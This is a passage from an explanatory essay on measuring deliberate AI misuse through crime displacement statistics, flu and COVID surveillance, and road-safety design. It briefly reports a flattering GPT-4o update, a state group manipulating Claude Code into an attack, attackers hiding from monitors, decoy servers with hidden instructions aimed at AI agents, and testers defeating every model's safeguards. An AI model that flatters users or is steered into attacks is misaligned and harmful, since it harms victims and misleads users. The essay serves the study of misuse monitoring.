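Crash statistics rely on the assumption that the cause of the harm doesn't react to the countermeasure. That holds for a guard rail, which drivers don't try to get around, but not for deliberate harm. A scammer who loses a chatbot account may open a new one or use a different chatbot. If the scammer switches chatbots, the first one's figures improve even if victims lose as much money as before.

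Attackers also try to avoid detection. Suppose people misuse a chatbot 1,000 times a month and the developer's monitor catches half of these. If the attackers get better at hiding and the monitor catches only a fifth, detected misuse falls from 500 cases a month to 200, although the true amount hasn't changed.

### How harm moves

Criminologists use the term "displacement" for the movement of crime in response to a countermeasure. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American source of guidance for police forces, distinguishes changes of time, place, target, method and type of crime. A change of tool would normally count as a change of method, but it deserves its own category for AI because each developer sees only how its own models are used.

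| What changes | Ordinary crime | Misuse of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Burglars wait until extra patrols end. | A propaganda group goes quiet during an investigation and resumes later. |
| Place | Burglars move to the next estate. | A fraud ring turns to victims in another country. |
| Target | Thieves choose older cars. | A fraud ring turns from large companies to small ones. |
| Method | Terrorists turn from hijacking to kidnapping. | Fraudsters switch from fake phone calls to fake investment adverts. |
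| Tool | A forger buys a different printer. | A banned user moves to another chatbot. |

When new offenders take over from those the police have arrested, the center calls this replacement rather than displacement. The distinction matters to a developer because banning more accounts may help against a few persistent users but not against a steady supply of new ones.

### Car locks, bank cards and airports

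In the early 1960s West Germany required steering locks on all cars, and car theft fell by about 60%. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971. In London, new cars fell from about 21% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5% in 1973, and criminologists concluded that thieves had moved to older cars.

The percentages alone do not show that thieves switched to older cars. If thefts of new cars had fallen by 80% and nothing else had changed, new cars' share of thefts would also have dropped to 5%, from 21 in every 100 to about 4 in 83. The rise in thefts of older cars is better evidence, though car theft was rising in Britain anyway.

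British banks introduced cards with chips and PINs in the mid-2000s, which made stolen cards harder to use in shops. The banks' own figures show what happened to fraud:

| Losses | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and stolen cards | £114 million | £54 million |
| Purchases by internet, phone and post | £151 million | £328 million |
| All card fraud | £505 million | £610 million |

The chip probably prevented a lot of fraud in shops, and the figures for lost and stolen cards alone would have made it look like a great success. But total losses rose by a fifth. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because people were buying much more online.

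The best-known study of displacement in terrorism, Enders and Sandler (1993), examined the effect of the metal detectors that American airports installed in 1973. Using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, it found that the detectors reduced hijackings but led to more assassinations, kidnappings and other hostage-taking. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the substitution as one for one.

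A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of crime prevention research, the review found about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds, with no significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they probably cover many of the same attacks and don't independently confirm one another. The number of attacks is also a crude measure of harm, since a hijacking can endanger hundreds of people and an assassination usually has one target.

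### How often does crime move?

These cases are famous partly because the harm moved. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and street closures. Many of the evaluations had looked for several kinds of displacement, and also for the opposite effect, called diffusion, in which crime falls among targets that nobody had protected. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results:

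| What might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement was therefore far from universal. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, displacement, where it occurred, was smaller on average than the benefit. Diffusion can happen because offenders don't know exactly where the new protection ends and so avoid a wider area.

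However, the even balance between displacement and diffusion comes from the figures for place. In the other four rows combined, researchers found displacement in 28% of examinations and diffusion in 17%. Place probably matters least for AI misuse, because someone who wants a different chatbot doesn't have to travel. Changes of method matter much more, and researchers had examined those only 49 times.

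The percentages are also rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, a weaker standard than showing that it happened. Researchers can also miss displaced crime if offenders move to another police district or switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. Widening the search area deals with part of this problem. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas, found displacement uncommon there too.

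### Measuring displacement

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced the usual measure, the weighted displacement quotient. It compares three areas: the one that gets the countermeasure (R), a buffer zone next to it where crime might go (D), and a comparison area that neither the countermeasure nor the displaced crime should affect (C). With b for the count before and a for the count after, the formula is

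quotient = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

Suppose a housing estate fits new locks, and the police record these burglaries:

| Area | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Estate with new locks (R) | 200 | 120 |
| Surrounding streets (D) | 100 | 110 |
| Rest of the city (C) | 1,000 | 900 |

The numerator is 110/900 − 100/1,000 = 0.022 and the denominator is 120/900 − 200/1,000 = −0.067, so the quotient is about −0.33. A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled part of the benefit. A quotient below −1 means that displacement outweighed the benefit, and one above 0 means that the surrounding streets benefited too.

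The same result is easier to see as a count of burglaries. Burglary fell by 10% in the rest of the city, so without the locks we would expect 180 burglaries on the estate and 90 in the surrounding streets. The estate had 60 fewer than expected and the streets had 20 more. The increase in the streets offset a third of the estate's reduction, leaving a net reduction of 40 burglaries.

With counts this small, chance could account for much of the result. The 20 extra burglaries have a standard error of about 14, and the net reduction of 40 has one of about 25, so the estate's data are not convincing evidence that burglary moved or that the locks reduced it overall. The quotient also has no confidence interval. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, concluded that adding one was impossible and designed a different statistic,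 based on differences between counts, that does have one.

The formula also fails if the displaced crime ends up in the comparison area. Suppose the locks move 60 burglaries from the estate to the rest of the city and prevent none. Burglaries fall from 200 to 140 on the estate and rise from 1,000 to 1,060 in the rest of the city. Because burglary seems to be rising by 6% elsewhere, the expected number for the estate is 212, and the locks appear to have prevented 72 burglaries there.

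An evaluation of AI safeguards could easily overstate their effect in this way. If one developer blocks scammers and the evaluation uses rival chatbots as the comparison, every scammer who moves to a rival adds to misuse in the comparison group and makes the safeguard look more effective. A safer comparison would be hard to find, because a blocked user can go to almost any other model, including open-weight copies that nobody monitors.

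### Cox's objection to fixed attack probabilities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a way of estimating risk that engineers had developed for nuclear accidents:

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequences

The risk analyst Tony Cox criticised this formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). He and Gerald Brown developed a broader objection in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). An attacker may read the defender's estimate, or guess it from where the defences are, and then choose a different attack, whereas an earthquake doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of its probability. So a correct estimate can become wrong because the defender acts on it.

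Secrecy does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things that the defender doesn't know. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, both sides believe attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A defender who treats these numbers as fixed puts everything into stopping B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that the attacker learns it won't and tries A instead. With the losses assumed in the example, defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the defences between A and B saves 576,000.

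Their most useful example for incident statistics shows how a large and accurate record can point the wrong way. It contains more than 2,000 invented attacks:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both groups, but A succeeds more often overall because skilled attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who has only the bottom row would conclude that A is four times as likely to succeed and would strengthen the defences against it. If that pushed everybody to B, and each group kept its success rate with B, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%.

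The error comes from which attackers chose which attacks, so more data of the same kind would not help. The defender needs to know how skilled the attackers were, which incident records rarely show.

### What attackers cannot easily change

Ezell and colleagues saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and that of a natural disaster. Brown and Cox disputed this, and when Ezell objected, they replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that attackers "often have knowledge that we lack". This is a strong argument against treating past frequencies as fixed, but they can still be useful. In Brown and Cox's first example, if the attacker can learn only a little more about option B, B remains the better choice and the simple prediction is right.

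Real attackers also have habits, limited resources and limited skills. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that offenders prefer places, targets and methods they know, so displaced crime tends to stay close to the original. Even determined offenders need time to learn something new and commit fewer crimes in the meantime, while casual offenders often give up. When police closed streets and increased patrols in a London prostitution area, there was little sign that the women had moved elsewhere, and many left the trade. Identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no rise in other crimes the fraudsters might have turned to.

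The security data from 2025 and 2026 partly support this reply, since attackers changed their tools quickly but kept exploiting known weaknesses.

It is less reassuring for AI fraud. The center considers career offenders and people motivated by money the most likely to look for another way to commit crime, and organised scammers are usually both. Switching chatbots is also much easier than learning a different crime, because most chatbots accept the same plain language. So after a ban, scammers will probably change their tool more often than their type of fraud. The ban may still reduce harm if the new tool is worse or if switching takes time.

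Data on past fraud are therefore more useful for deciding which payments a bank should check than for deciding which chatbot to restrict. A payment check works whichever model wrote the scam message, although fraudsters may look for another way to move the money.

### What AI threat reports show

Several AI developers publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and a later version of the paper draw on many of these reports. In 2024, OpenAI and Google mostly described attackers using chatbots to work faster. During 2025, Google reported an underground market in AI tools for attackers. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's programming agent, Claude Code, into carrying out a large-scale attack with little human involvement.

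Banned users can turn to the underground market, but there is little public evidence of how many do. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts involved in phishing, and that their users had also been looking into DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Their interest in a second tool came before the ban, so it isn't evidence of displacement. A case that OpenAI published in February 2026 comes closer. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, but OpenAI found signs that the campaign went ahead anyway. This suggests that a refusal may not stop an operation, though one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

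The largest set of figures comes from the telecoms company Verizon, whose 2026 report on data breaches used records from Anthropic. Between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic confirmed that 793 attackers had broken its rules. Half of them had asked for help with about 15 or more distinct techniques, and a few with 40 to 50. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers do familiar things faster and on a larger scale. The figures are useful evidence of what attackers want from a chatbot, but they cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught and do not show what those people did after losing access.

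No single developer can tell from its own bans how many scammers there are or what they do after its safeguards improve. Suppose three developers each ban 100 scammers in a year. Those could be 300 people who each tried one chatbot or 100 people who tried all three. If the first developer strengthens its safeguards and bans only 50 the next year, the other 50 may have given up, moved to a rival, downloaded an open-weight model or become better at hiding. The developers could rule out some of these explanations by comparing records of banned accounts, but those records would not include people who use open-weight models on their own computers.

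### Why the trends in cyberattacks and scams remain unknown

Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies were becoming more harmful relative to exposure. Incident databases were little help because they had so few matching cases. The AI Incident Database had one for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year. The OECD's monitor had three and four for the same periods.

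Verizon's reports contain far more breaches, but the result depends on which years and companies the analyst compares. The April version of the paper used a rise in breaches at large financial companies, from 87 to 117, and concluded with medium confidence that harm was increasing. In the next year's data, the figure fell to 50. The later version attributes the fall mainly to noise and to changes in which organisations send Verizon their data, and it calls the trend unclassifiable.

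| Verizon's count of breaches in finance and insurance | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies known to be large | 117 | 50 |
| Companies of unknown size | 648 | 892 |
| All companies | 927 | 1,300 |

Most of the breaches were at companies whose size Verizon did not know. Breaches at large companies fell by more than half if none of those companies was large, but rose from 765 to 942 if all of them were. Large financial companies must disclose breaches but can often deal with failed attacks privately, so almost every recorded incident at these companies is a breach.

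None of these figures separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Mengesha and colleagues count an attack as AI-enabled if the attacker used AI in any way. This definition is clear, but under it the number of AI-enabled attacks will rise as attackers adopt chatbots for routine work, even if they carry out the same attacks and steal the same amount.

The later version of the paper could not classify deepfake investment scams either. Official fraud data cover people's losses much better than they cover whether a video was fake. The investment fraud losses that Americans reported to the FBI rose from $4.57 billion in 2023 to $6.57 billion in 2024, but those totals do not separate out scams that used deepfakes.

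For fraud that uses cloned voices, the trend in harm also depends on how exposure is measured. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people are vulnerable by combining census data with surveys of how often people encounter scams. But the fraudsters decide how many of those people to call. Suppose they make 100,000 calls one year and defraud 1,000 people, then make a million calls the next year and defraud 5,000. An analyst could correctly call the trend "escalating" because harm per vulnerable person rose fivefold, or "mitigating" because harm per call halved.

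Their general method also assumes that reporting biases stay roughly the same from one period to the next, and so don't distort the trend. Attackers who learn to avoid detection change the bias, and they are most likely to do so just after the developer adds a new safeguard, when it most wants to know whether the safeguard worked.

### Which measures still work?

A measure of deliberate harm is more reliable if it also covers what attackers might switch to. Total card fraud included purchases both in shops and online, so British banks could see that lower losses in one had not reduced the total. Total fraud losses would similarly include scams regardless of which chatbot the scammer used, if any.

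A broad total can hide a safeguard's success. Suppose deepfakes account for 5% of investment fraud losses, and a safeguard halves those losses without displacing any of them to other kinds of fraud. Total losses would fall by 2.5%, which would be hard to notice in a series that rose by 44% in a year. A few very large thefts can also change the total more than thousands of ordinary ones. Analysts therefore need both a narrow measure, to see whether the safeguard works against its target, and a broad one, to look for losses that have moved elsewhere.

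Reported losses depend on how many victims come forward. A study for the US Federal Trade Commission found that only 4.8% of victims of common consumer frauds complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. If that share rose to 6%, complaints would increase by a quarter even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. Surveys avoid this problem because researchers choose whom to ask. Surveys can also count people who lost money to a kind of scam that no agency has a category for yet.

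Surveys have to be large. If 2% of 20,000 adults have lost money to fraud in the past year, the survey finds about 400 victims, and the estimated rate has an error of about 5%. If one in 20 of those victims heard a cloned voice, the survey finds only 20 such cases, and the error is about 22%. Victims may also not know that the voice was fake, though they usually find out their money is gone. A survey that runs for many years should therefore ask every respondent about losses first and the method second, so that the main figure remains comparable when methods change.

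## How does disease surveillance keep up with evolving pathogens?

Influenza viruses also get past defences, though not by design. As people acquire antibodies through infection or vaccination, viruses that are better at evading those antibodies spread more easily, so an old vaccine gradually stops matching the viruses in circulation. Health agencies have dealt with this for nearly 75 years through surveillance, which in public health means continuously collecting and analysing data on harm to act on it. For flu, they collect samples of the virus and count the people it makes ill.

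### From swab to vaccine

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network of 165 institutions in 138 countries, areas or territories. Its laboratories collect and test 10 to 12 million samples a year, according to press remarks in WHO's *Post-presser links* (2026). Coverage is uneven. WHO divides the world into 17 zones, and in 2019 only eight of them sent enough samples before the vaccine meeting to reliably identify new variants. WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) describes plans to add specialist centres in Senegal, South Africa and Hong Kong.

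Some samples come from sentinel sites, which are clinics chosen in advance to test patients by fixed rules, whether or not anything unusual is happening. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* (Kirsebom, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) used samples from sentinel practices across England. Laboratories test these samples as they arrive. The study also used hospital samples, but some regions send those in batches, so early in the season they may not represent the whole country.

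Laboratories then sequence some of the viruses, paying most attention to the gene for haemagglutinin, the surface protein that flu antibodies attach to. In mid-2025, sequencing revealed a new branch of the H3N2 subtype, now called subclade K, with at least seven mutations that its parent branch lacked.

Such mutations matter most if they help the virus evade antibodies. To test this, researchers infect ferrets with a known strain and take their serum, the liquid part of blood that contains antibodies. Flu viruses make red blood cells clump together, and antibodies that recognise the virus prevent this. The researchers repeatedly dilute the serum by half. The titre is the greatest dilution that still prevents clumping.

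WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) reports that serum from ferrets infected with a strain representing the 2025–26 northern vaccine had a titre of 320 against that strain but 40 or less against every subclade K virus tested. In Australia, *Extended influenza seasons in Australia and New Zealand in 2025* found a reaction at least eight times weaker for 204 of 205 subclade K viruses. Serum raised against subclade K worked well against K but had a titre below 40 against an older branch still circulating in Africa and Asia. Updating a vaccine may therefore weaken protection against viruses the old one covered.

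Experts meet every February to choose flu vaccine strains for the next northern winter, and every September for the southern one. They choose this early because manufacturers need at least six months, according to *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*, by Maloney, Reeves and colleagues, reports that the CDC first identified subclade K in June 2025, too late for the experts to consider it when choosing strains for that winter. In February 2026 they added subclade K to the next northern vaccine and replaced the other two strains as well. In September they kept all three for the southern vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*.

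### How well did the vaccine work?

Researchers measure flu vaccine effectiveness every year with a test-negative design. Among people who sought care for a respiratory illness and were tested for flu, they compare those who tested positive (the cases) with those who tested negative (the controls). If the vaccine works, the cases should be less likely than the controls to have been vaccinated.

odds ratio = (vaccinated cases ÷ unvaccinated cases) ÷ (vaccinated controls ÷ unvaccinated controls)

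effectiveness = (1 − odds ratio) × 100%

One American network had these outpatients in 2025–26, according to the CDC:

| Flu test | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 214 | 517 |
| Negative | 949 | 1,700 |

The odds ratio is (214 ÷ 517) ÷ (949 ÷ 1,700) ≈ 0.74, so effectiveness is about 26%. After adjusting for age, place and date of illness, the researchers got 24%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 38%.

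The method does not require knowing how many people caught flu or were exposed to it. The controls show how common vaccination is among people who seek care when they are ill, which removes much of the difference between people who see doctors and people who don't. The method assumes that flu vaccination does not change the risk of other respiratory illnesses. It also cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. Maloney and colleagues, for example, did not adjust for patients' other medical conditions.

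CDC's *Past Seasons' Vaccine Effectiveness Estimates* shows how much the results vary:

| Season | Effectiveness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 10% | −36% to 40% |
| 2010–11 | 60% | 53% to 66% |
| 2014–15 | 19% | 10% to 27% |
| 2018–19 | 29% | 21% to 35% |
| 2024–25 | 56% | 54% to 58% |
| 2025–26 | 36% | 33% to 39% |

The figures for the last two seasons are preliminary and come from a different, much larger network, so they are easier to compare with each other than with those from earlier years.

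By a rough calculation, the fall in vaccine effectiveness from 56% to 36% may have led to about 3 million more flu illnesses in the United States. The CDC estimates that flu caused at least 26 million illnesses there between October 2025 and February 2026, and about 47% of people were vaccinated. If the vaccine was 36% effective against all of these illnesses, it prevented about 5 million more. At 56%, it would have prevented about 8 million. The wrong forecast probably explains only part of that difference, because H3N2 dominated the season and vaccines often work less well against it even when the match is better. The estimate also doesn't include the people whom those 3 million infected.

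### Ferrets and people

The ferret tests suggested that the flu vaccine would protect people less well than it did. In England, all ten subclade K viruses that Kirsebom and colleagues tested reacted more than 32 times more weakly to serum against the egg-grown vaccine strain. Yet early in the season the vaccine was 72–75% effective in children and 32–39% effective in adults at preventing emergency visits and hospital admissions, which is within the usual range. These estimates came soon after vaccination, when protection is usually strongest, and most English children receive a nasal spray that may protect against a wider range of strains.

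The vaccine alliance Gavi gives a likely reason for the discrepancy in *What happened to the feared 'subclade K' flu strain?*. A laboratory ferret has usually been exposed to flu once, whereas an adult human has been exposed many times and has a wider range of antibodies. In *Assessment of human immunity to A/H3N2 influenza subclade K during 2025 emergence*, Harvey, Welsh and colleagues (2026) measured antibodies in 243 people aged 1 to 105. They found existing antibody reactions to subclade K in every age group, and the vaccine strengthened them. They recommend adding human serum to routine risk assessments.

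The results from human serum were mixed, however. *Cross-sectional study on protective antibodies against influenza A virus subtypes* found that only 14.8% of 886 people in Portugal had protective levels of antibodies against subclade K in August 2025. In Hong Kong, *Population immunity, post-vaccine and post-infection antibody responses to influenza A (H3N2)* found more cross-reaction than ferret data had suggested, but low immunity in the population by mid-2025. These results are compatible with Harvey's, because people can have detectable antibodies but too few to prevent infection. The problem was real, but the ferret data probably exaggerated it, and yearly measurements of effectiveness were needed to show by how much.

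### How Omicron was found

The spread of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, tested whether surveillance could work faster. In November 2021, laboratories in South Africa's Gauteng province noticed that more and more samples were positive for only two of the three viral genes that a common test looks for. Sequencing there and in Botswana revealed a variant with more than 30 mutations in the spike protein, which many antibodies target.

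South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant to WHO on 24 November 2021. Two days later, WHO named it Omicron and classified it as a variant of concern. The earliest confirmed sample had been collected on 9 November, 17 days before the classification. Nobody yet knew how many people Omicron would kill, but its mutations and rapid spread were enough to justify a warning.

A vaccine adapted to Omicron took much longer. British regulators approved the first one in August 2022, by which time a descendant called BA.5 had replaced the original Omicron variant.

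### Reading growth from a variant's share

Epidemiologists can estimate how fast a variant is gaining on its rivals from its share of samples. If p is the share, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). When a variant has a constant growth advantage s, the logarithm of these odds rises by s every day:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) on day t = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) on day 0 + s × t

When a new variant's share is 1%, its odds are 1 to 99, and at 50% they are 1 to 1. With an advantage of 0.1 a day, the variant takes ln(99) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 46 days to rise from 1% to 50%. An early South African estimate put Omicron's advantage over the previous variant, Delta, at about 0.24 a day, at which the same rise takes 19 days.

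The estimate improves quickly as the variant spreads. Suppose a country sequences 200 samples a week and finds the new variant in 5 of them the first week and 10 the next. This suggests an advantage of about 0.10 a day, but the standard error is 0.08, so the variant may not be gaining at all. If the advantage stayed the same, about 59 of the 200 samples would be the new variant three weeks later, and the standard error would be below 0.02.

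Subclade K made up 2 of the 11 H3N2 viruses sequenced in England between mid-May and late August 2025, and 156 of the 179 sequenced in the next nine weeks. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, its growth advantage over other H3N2 viruses was about 0.04 a day, with a standard error of about 0.01. Almost all of that error comes from the small number of summer samples. Laboratories have the fewest samples when few people are ill, which is also when an early warning would be most useful.

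Researchers can estimate a variant's share of infections without estimating the total number of infections, provided that the samples are representative. But the share doesn't show whether total infections are rising, since a variant can take over while an epidemic shrinks. It also doesn't show whether the variant spreads faster because it is more contagious or because it evades immunity.

### Sewage and forecasts

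Clinics can sample only people who seek care. People infected with SARS-CoV-2 shed the virus in their faeces, so samples from a sewage works cover everyone connected to it, including those who never take a test. Sewage collected in New York on 21 November 2021 turned out to contain mutations typical of Omicron, ten days before the United States confirmed its first Omicron case. Wastewater shows roughly how much virus is present and which variants, but not who is ill or whether they were vaccinated.

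Researchers also try to predict which mutations will come next. In some experiments, they make thousands of versions of a viral protein and test which ones escape antibodies. EVEscape, a machine learning model published in 2023, used only data from before the pandemic and did about as well as such experiments at anticipating which mutations later appeared in SARS-CoV-2. For flu, *Near real-time data on the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza virus* describes 27,409 measurements on serum from 302 people, made in time for the February 2026 choice of vaccine strains. Many people had weaker antibodies against subclade K, and even weaker ones against K viruses with extra mutations in two regions, so laboratories can watch for mutations there.

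Predicting that an existing variant will spread is much easier than predicting a new one. Specialists expected subclade K to dominate the 2025–26 season once they saw it growing, but nobody forecast it in time to include it in the vaccine. Omicron was even harder to predict because it did not descend from Delta, and its closest known relatives had circulated in mid-2020.

### What would count as a sample of AI?

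Health agencies track the virus itself as well as the harm it does, which is how they could warn about Omicron before its death toll was known. Most public AI incident records begin only after something has gone wrong, and often do not name the model version. A closer equivalent of flu surveillance might look like this:

| Disease surveillance | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Swab from a patient | A flagged conversation, an agent's log or a scam message |
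| Genetic sequence | The model version, its filter settings and the technique used |
| Variant | A new model version or a new way of getting around safeguards |
| Antibody test | Trying new attacks on existing safeguards |
| Sentinel clinic | A decoy server, or a bank that asks every fraud victim the same questions |
| Wastewater | Anonymous totals from all of a developer's traffic |

Choosing what to sample matters more than collecting a large sample. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a random sample of 10,000. Flu laboratories avoid this problem by mostly sampling people who are already ill. Developers could similarly sample conversations that their monitors have flagged, and add a smaller random sample to find what the monitors miss.

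The growth formula suits attack techniques better than model versions. A version's share jumps when its developer moves customers to it, whether or not the version is dangerous. Attackers choose their own techniques, so a technique's rising share may mean that it works. If a new technique has a growth advantage of 0.1 a day and a developer notices it when it makes up 5% of flagged attempts, the developer has about 29 days before it makes up half of them.

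Vaccine makers need forecasts mainly because production takes so long. AI developers can often respond to what they detect instead, because they can change a filter in a day. Forecasts remain important where the countermeasure is slow, such as a law, or where nobody can recall the model because its weights are public.

### Who has tried it?

Abraham and colleagues borrow most directly from public health. They classify incidents into phases and propose a response for each, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting, audits and recertification. If their model gave a type of incident a high probability of rapid expansion, that could trigger a human review. However, none of the data they use identifies the AI model version or technique involved, just as counting flu patients without taking swabs doesn't identify the strain.

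Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has built something like a sentinel site. It set up decoy servers that looked easy to hack and contained hidden instructions that an AI agent might follow but a person or an ordinary program would not. In early 2025 it reported more than eight million attacks over three months, of which eight looked like the work of AI agents. That figure is now out of date, but repeating the experiment would show how much has changed. The decoys can miss agents that ignore the instructions, and attackers may learn to recognise the decoys.

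Britain's AI Security Institute does something like the antibody test. Its staff try to break the safeguards of successive models. In December 2025 it reported that they had succeeded with every system tested, though some took far more effort than others. Results from skilled testers, like those from ferrets, may be a poor guide to what happens outside the laboratory, so they need checking against real misuse.

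Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, samples conversations with Claude and classifies them by task. Repeated samples can show a change in use before any resulting harm becomes visible. But Anthropic decides what to sample and publish, and the index does not measure harm. These projects also use different samples and categories, so nobody can combine their results to estimate a technique's share across all AI systems, the way WHO's network can estimate a flu variant's share.

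### Where the comparison breaks down

Attackers adapt deliberately, which can make even a good method unreliable. Suppose a bank offers customers an app that detects cloned voices and uses a test-negative design to test whether the app works. The cases are fraud victims who heard a cloned voice, and the controls are victims of other scams.

| Fraud victims | With the app | Without the app |
|---|---|---|
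| Cloned voice | 50 | 200 |
| Other scam, if blocked scammers give up | 100 | 200 |
| Other scam, if blocked scammers switch | 150 | 200 |

The app prevents 50 of 100 cloned-voice frauds against its users. If the blocked scammers give up, the formula correctly gives 50% effectiveness. If they all switch to another scam and succeed, the result rises to 67%, even though users lose money just as often as they would have without the app. As with the displaced burglaries, the harm has moved into the comparison group. This problem is rare with flu vaccines, because a blocked flu virus does not cause a different disease instead.

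Another difference is that governments hold the samples, so flu surveillance depends on their willingness to share them. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO members settled the dispute in 2011 with an agreement that linked the sharing of viruses to access to vaccines and other benefits. Sharing information can also hurt a country, as when South Africa's prompt warning about Omicron led other countries to ban flights from the region within days.

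AI developers have similar reasons to withhold samples, since competitors could learn from them and the public might punish the most open company. An agreement like the one on flu would need to give developers something in return, such as early warning of techniques seen at other companies. It still would not cover private copies of open-weight models.

AI systems can gain abilities that earlier versions lacked. Omicron differed sharply from earlier COVID-19 variants, but it was still a respiratory virus that existing tests could detect, and earlier immunity still gave some protection against severe disease. A sentinel site set up to look for bad advice will not find unauthorised payments by a chatbot that has just gained the ability to spend money.

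WHO prepares for jumps by also monitoring flu in animals. Its September 2026 consultation had to consider whether to develop new candidate vaccine viruses, which are the starting material for vaccines against strains that do not yet spread among people (WHO, 2026). For AI, the equivalent would be testing models before release and preparing safeguards for any new abilities the tests reveal. This works only if the tests cover the right behavior, and OpenAI did not test for flattery before releasing its flattering GPT-4o update.

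## Can safety be designed without waiting for a crash history?

Flu laboratories and crash investigators learn from harm that has already begun, but road engineers can also act earlier. They estimate how much force a human body can survive, then design roads and cars to keep the force in a foreseeable crash below that limit. They can do this without knowing who will crash or why. Similar limits on AI systems might protect people from attacks that nobody has seen yet.

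### Injury as too much energy

Haddon held that people get hurt when more energy reaches the body than it can absorb. That limit can be surprisingly high. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, cite De Haven's study of falls and a later test by the US Air Force doctor John Stapp. Strapped into a rocket sled, Stapp slowed from 632 miles an hour to a stop in 1.4 seconds, an average of about 21 times the acceleration of gravity, and suffered no permanent injury. Such results suggested that most fatal injuries were preventable.

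In 1973 Haddon set out ten strategies for keeping harmful energy away from people or limiting the damage it does. They appear below as listed in *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)*, with a road safety example for each.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Close a street to cars |
| Reduce its amount | Lower the speed limit |
| Prevent its release | Fit stability control to stop skids |
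| Change how fast or where it is released | Build a front end that crumples gradually |
| Separate people from it in space or time | Build a footbridge |
| Put a barrier in between | Put a rail between opposing lanes |
| Change its basic qualities | Soften the front of the car |
| Make people more resistant | Treat brittle bones |
| Counter the damage | Stop the bleeding at the roadside |
| Stabilise, heal and rehabilitate | Provide surgery and physiotherapy |

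Haddon thought the same approach would work for pollutants, drugs and microbes. One of his four case studies was about mobs damaging the White House, so he did not limit the list to accidents.

### Vision Zero

In the mid-1990s, Sweden's new transport minister asked the national road administration what the country's long-term target for road deaths should be. Tingvall, its director of traffic safety, recalls answering "Zero!" In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted this goal, called Vision Zero, for deaths and serious injuries. Vision Zero assumes that people will make mistakes, and gives the designers of roads and vehicles the final responsibility for making those mistakes survivable. Other countries use much the same method under the name Safe System.

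Claes Tingvall and Narelle Haworth turned the goal into design rules in 1999. For each type of crash that a road allows, they proposed a highest speed, assuming good cars and belted occupants:

| Crash that could happen | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| A car hits the side of another car | 50 km/h |
| Two cars collide head-on | 70 km/h |
| None of these | 100 km/h or more |

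If a 90 km/h road has nothing between the opposing lanes, an engineer can lower the limit to 70 or install a barrier without waiting for a head-on collision there. Travelwest's *Vision Zero* gives central barriers on 110 km/h roads and 30 km/h limits in towns as examples of the policy in practice.

### How dangerous is 50 km/h?

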